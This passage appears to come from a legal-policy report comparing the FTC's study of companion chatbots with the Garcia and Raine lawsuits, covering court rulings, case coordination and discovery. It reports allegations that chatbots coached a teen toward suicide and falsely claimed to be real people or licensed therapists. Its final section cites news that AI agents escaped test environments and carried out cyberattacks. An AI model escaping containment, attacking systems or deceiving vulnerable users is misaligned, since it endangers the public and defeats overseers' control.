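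## How the inquiry and the lawsuits bear on each other

TJLP could help families sue companies, even though it could not make the FTC act on its complaints. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, and Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Garcia's case produced an early ruling on whether a chatbot app is a product. An FTC commissioner cited the Raines' case on the day the agency announced its study.

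### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued in federal court in Florida after her son, Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024. Her suit named Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had worked on chatbots at Google before starting the company, and Google later supplied it with computing power, licensed its technology and rehired them both.

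Garcia alleged that the app was defectively designed because it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, and did not let them exclude indecent content. She also alleged that the company gave its characters human mannerisms, such as stuttering and saying "Uhm", and that many of them insisted they were real people when users asked. On the failure-to-warn claim, she said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.

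The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the First Amendment's free speech protections covered the chatbots' output, and that product liability law did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. In an order filed on May 21, 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of the claims continue. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. She did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

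In her ruling on product liability, Conway treated Character.AI as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check could therefore support a claim, but a character's remarks about suicide could not do so on their own. The line may be hard to draw, because Conway counted the characters' human mannerisms among the design choices, and a chatbot expresses many of them in words.

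Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the language model's output was speech at that stage, so the company could have argued the point again later. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. They had compared the characters to those in video games without showing how the two were alike. She also drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to a language model.

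Both sides of the debate have described the order loosely. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the judge had rejected the free speech argument, but she had only declined to accept it so early in the case. In a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, Jain said the ruling recognised Garcia's right to hold companies accountable for "marketing a defective product that led to her child's death". Garcia still had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free speech group FIRE, criticises the First Amendment analysis as "cursory". That seems harsh for a discussion of about eight pages, though the judge did leave the main question for later.

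Garcia also sued under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, which resembles Section 5 of the FTC Act. Conway allowed this claim because Garcia had alleged that characters claimed to be real and that Sewell believed them. But Conway noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters were licensed. The FTC does not need to identify a child who believed the licences were real, so the false licences in the June 2025 complaint may suit an FTC case better than a family's claim for damages.

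The case never reached a jury. Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, said a court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the remaining defendants, who had also settled four other cases. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) described the agreement as one "in principle". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Unless a party reopened it, no appeal court will review Conway's reasoning in this case.

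### Raine v. OpenAI

The Raines sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors in California state court. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached their son Adam towards suicide and isolated him from people who loved him. Their claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

TJLP helped prepare and file the Raines' complaint but had left the case by November 14, 2025. It disclosed this in a petition to coordinate the Raine case with seven others, which is attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The petition lists Edelson PC as the Raines' only remaining law firm and gives no reason for the change.

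The petition also summarises the design defects alleged in all eight cases. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT kept a lasting memory of intimate details, imitated human empathy, affirmed users' emotions, pressed them to continue conversations, and was available at any hour. They argue that these features made people psychologically dependent on it, and that OpenAI failed to warn users and parents of the risks. All eight cases concern GPT-4o, the model Adam used.

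OpenAI answered that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's argument that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Both points are relevant to what caused his death, but they do not settle whether the design was safe, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still continue a harmful conversation. The Raines could also argue that a company should expect some of its users to be suicidal already.

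TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center had filed the other seven cases on November 6. A week earlier, Jain had predicted that the next wave of lawsuits would concern adults, and six of the seven did. The two firms wanted one judge to handle all eight cases, and OpenAI supported them. Matthew Raine, a former TJLP client, opposed the plan, perhaps because his case was the oldest and he did not want to wait for the others.

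On February 3, 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court approved coordination of 12 cases, including Raine. It paused the cases until a judge took charge of them but still required the parties to discuss any unresolved discovery problems. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge, and MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that he had approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs. By then, Microsoft was also a defendant in the coordinated cases.

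The group had grown to 33 cases by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). TJLP, now called Tech Justice Law, had announced three new suits against OpenAI in October, and Jain represents the family in one of them (Tech Justice Law, 2026). There appears to be no public trial date for the Raine case and no public ruling on whether its claims are legally sound.

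OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, as Character Technologies argued about its app. If the court agrees, the families could lose their strict liability claims, which do not require proof that a company was careless, but they could still argue negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, calls the outcome uncertain because courts have usually treated software as a service. Conway's order may help the families, but she applied Florida law, and a California judge does not have to follow her.

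### How the Raine case reached the FTC

The clearest link between TJLP's lawsuits and the inquiry is the statement Commissioner Mark Meador issued on September 11, 2025, sixteen days after the Raines sued. Meador opened with Adam's death and quoted two messages that ChatGPT allegedly sent him, citing the Raines' complaint. He also cited a *New York Times* article about Sewell Setzer's death. The Raines' lawsuit did not by itself cause the inquiry, since Meador was one of three commissioners and Holyoak had been calling for a study since April. But the complaint gave Meador details of private conversations that the FTC would otherwise have had to get from the family or OpenAI.

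Meador also wrote that "these chatbots are products like any other", which is close to what the families need a court to accept for their strict liability claims. His remark will not settle the matter in court, because he was writing about consumer protection law, not product liability. The FTC has an advantage over the families because Section 5 applies to services as well as products, so the agency could bring a case over ChatGPT without first settling whether it is a product.

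He was less certain than the families about why chatbots behave as they allegedly do. He called the answers "far from clear" and quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which states that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. OpenAI could use this uncertainty to argue that it had not foreseen a particular reply. The families could respond that a company should not offer children a product whose behaviour it cannot predict.

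### What each route can uncover

The FTC and the families want much of the same information, but they get it by different means and can do different things with it.

| | FTC's 6(b) study | A family's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who demands information | The Commission | The family's lawyers, under a judge's supervision |
| Who must answer | Seven companies | The defendants, and outsiders who receive a subpoena |
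| What they must provide | Sworn written reports and documents | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony |
| Who sees it first | FTC commissioners and staff | The lawyers on both sides and their experts |
| Confidentiality | The FTC publishes confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form | A judge can restrict access, though some evidence may become public at trial |
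| Possible result | A public report | Damages, a settlement, or a court order to change a practice |
| Time | Begun in September 2025, with a report expected in 2027 | About 15 months to a settlement for Garcia, and over 15 months without a trial for the Raines |

The FTC can compare companies, which a family suing one of them usually cannot. If six companies had tested how their chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers and the seventh had not, the special reports should show it. A lawsuit allows closer questioning. The FTC asked OpenAI to describe its safety testing in writing, while the Raines' lawyers could question the people who did the testing about Matthew Raine's claim that the company had rushed it. The lawyers who petitioned for coordination expected to take testimony from at least 20 company staff across the eight cases and to collect terabytes of data.

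But when they filed the petition in mid-November 2025, discovery had not begun in any of the eight cases, and the nominal deadline for the companies' reports to the FTC had already passed.

The families have no right to see those reports, and a freedom of information request would probably not get them any confidential business information. They could still seek many of the same documents from OpenAI, because giving copies to a regulator does not make a company's records immune from discovery. A request for everything OpenAI had sent the FTC might be too broad, since the agency also asked about matters with little bearing on a particular death, such as monthly profits. The lawyers would probably do better to use the FTC's published questions as a guide and ask, for example, who approved GPT-4o for release and which safety measures OpenAI had rejected.

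The FTC's final report may be less useful in court because it may not name companies, and the judge would have to decide whether a jury could see it. It could still help the families' experts show what other companies knew or did at the time, which matters when a jury decides whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

Information can also pass from the lawsuits to the government. Court papers are usually public, so Meador could quote the Raines' complaint and Garcia (2025) could attach papers from her case to her Senate testimony. Evidence from discovery is harder to share, especially if a company claims it is a trade secret, as Character Technologies did with Sewell's last messages. When a case settles, such evidence may never become public, and the FTC would have to demand it from the company.

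### Studying first or suing first

In a June 2026 interview with MLex (2026), Ferguson said that the companies were cooperating, that data was already arriving, and that he expected to publish the report "sometime next year". These studies usually take about five years, and Ferguson worried that if this one took that long, the industry would have changed too much for the report to be useful.

He hoped it would help Congress and state legislatures, whose debates had relied mainly on anecdotes and high-profile incidents. At least seven states had already restricted how chatbots interact with minors. The report will also inform the FTC's own enforcement, but he wanted to understand the industry first. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he said.

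Ferguson planned to rely on established rules against deception, unfairness and false advertising. To decide whether a company misled people, the FTC needs to know what consumers expected from the chatbot, and he thought the companies' data would help with that. In an unfairness case, it must also weigh injury against benefits. A few terrible cases can show that serious injury is possible, but not how common it is or how many people a chatbot helps.

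The families had good reasons not to wait for the FTC's study. Florida and California generally allow two years to bring a wrongful death claim, so Garcia's deadline would have been February 2026 and the Raines' April 2027, possibly before the FTC publishes anything. The study also cannot compensate them. Without the Raines' lawsuit, Meador would have had less evidence to cite when he argued for the study.

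Suing first also has drawbacks. Lawyers choose cases with severe harm and strong evidence, so the cases are weak evidence about the typical user. Garcia's case settled without a verdict on whether Character.AI was defective, so other families have none to rely on. Even the coordinated cases against OpenAI may not establish anything about the other six companies in the study.

Ferguson did not object to other people suing. He said he had "respect" for Florida's attorney general, who had brought a wide-ranging civil case against OpenAI and Altman that month. He was cautious about what the FTC itself should do, and families and states can sue while it studies the market. But the FTC could leave a harmful practice alone until 2027 or later, even if the companies' answers had already revealed it. It does not have to wait for the report, since it can investigate a single company at any time.

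Miller and Kowarski (2025), in *FTC's Meador sees 'real harm' to kids from AI chatbots*, reported that Meador considered the potential harm to children "particularly acute" but wanted the FTC to "avoid any kind of ex ante regulation of an entire industry", meaning rules that companies must follow before anyone has shown that they did something wrong. His warning would count against a general licensing scheme for chatbots, but it is a weak argument against TJLP's lawsuits, which seek to hold particular companies responsible for alleged past harm. In his September statement, he had said that the FTC "should not hesitate to act" if later investigations showed that a company had broken the law.

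### The separate investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, but it appears to be separate from the chatbot study. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported the agency's confirmation on September 30. The article mentioned incidents in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI agents, systems that perform tasks with little supervision, had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. CBS News also reported that by mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed both companies for information about possible consumer protection violations, including documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards.

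OpenAI is answering the FTC in two matters, while Anthropic did not receive an order in the chatbot study. The newer investigation could lead more directly to charges than the study, because the FTC is looking for possible violations. Its questions about safeguards and privacy might overlap with what the Raines and TJLP's clients want to know about ChatGPT. However, the FTC has not said that it is examining teenagers' deaths or the design of companion chatbots, and it declined to comment further.
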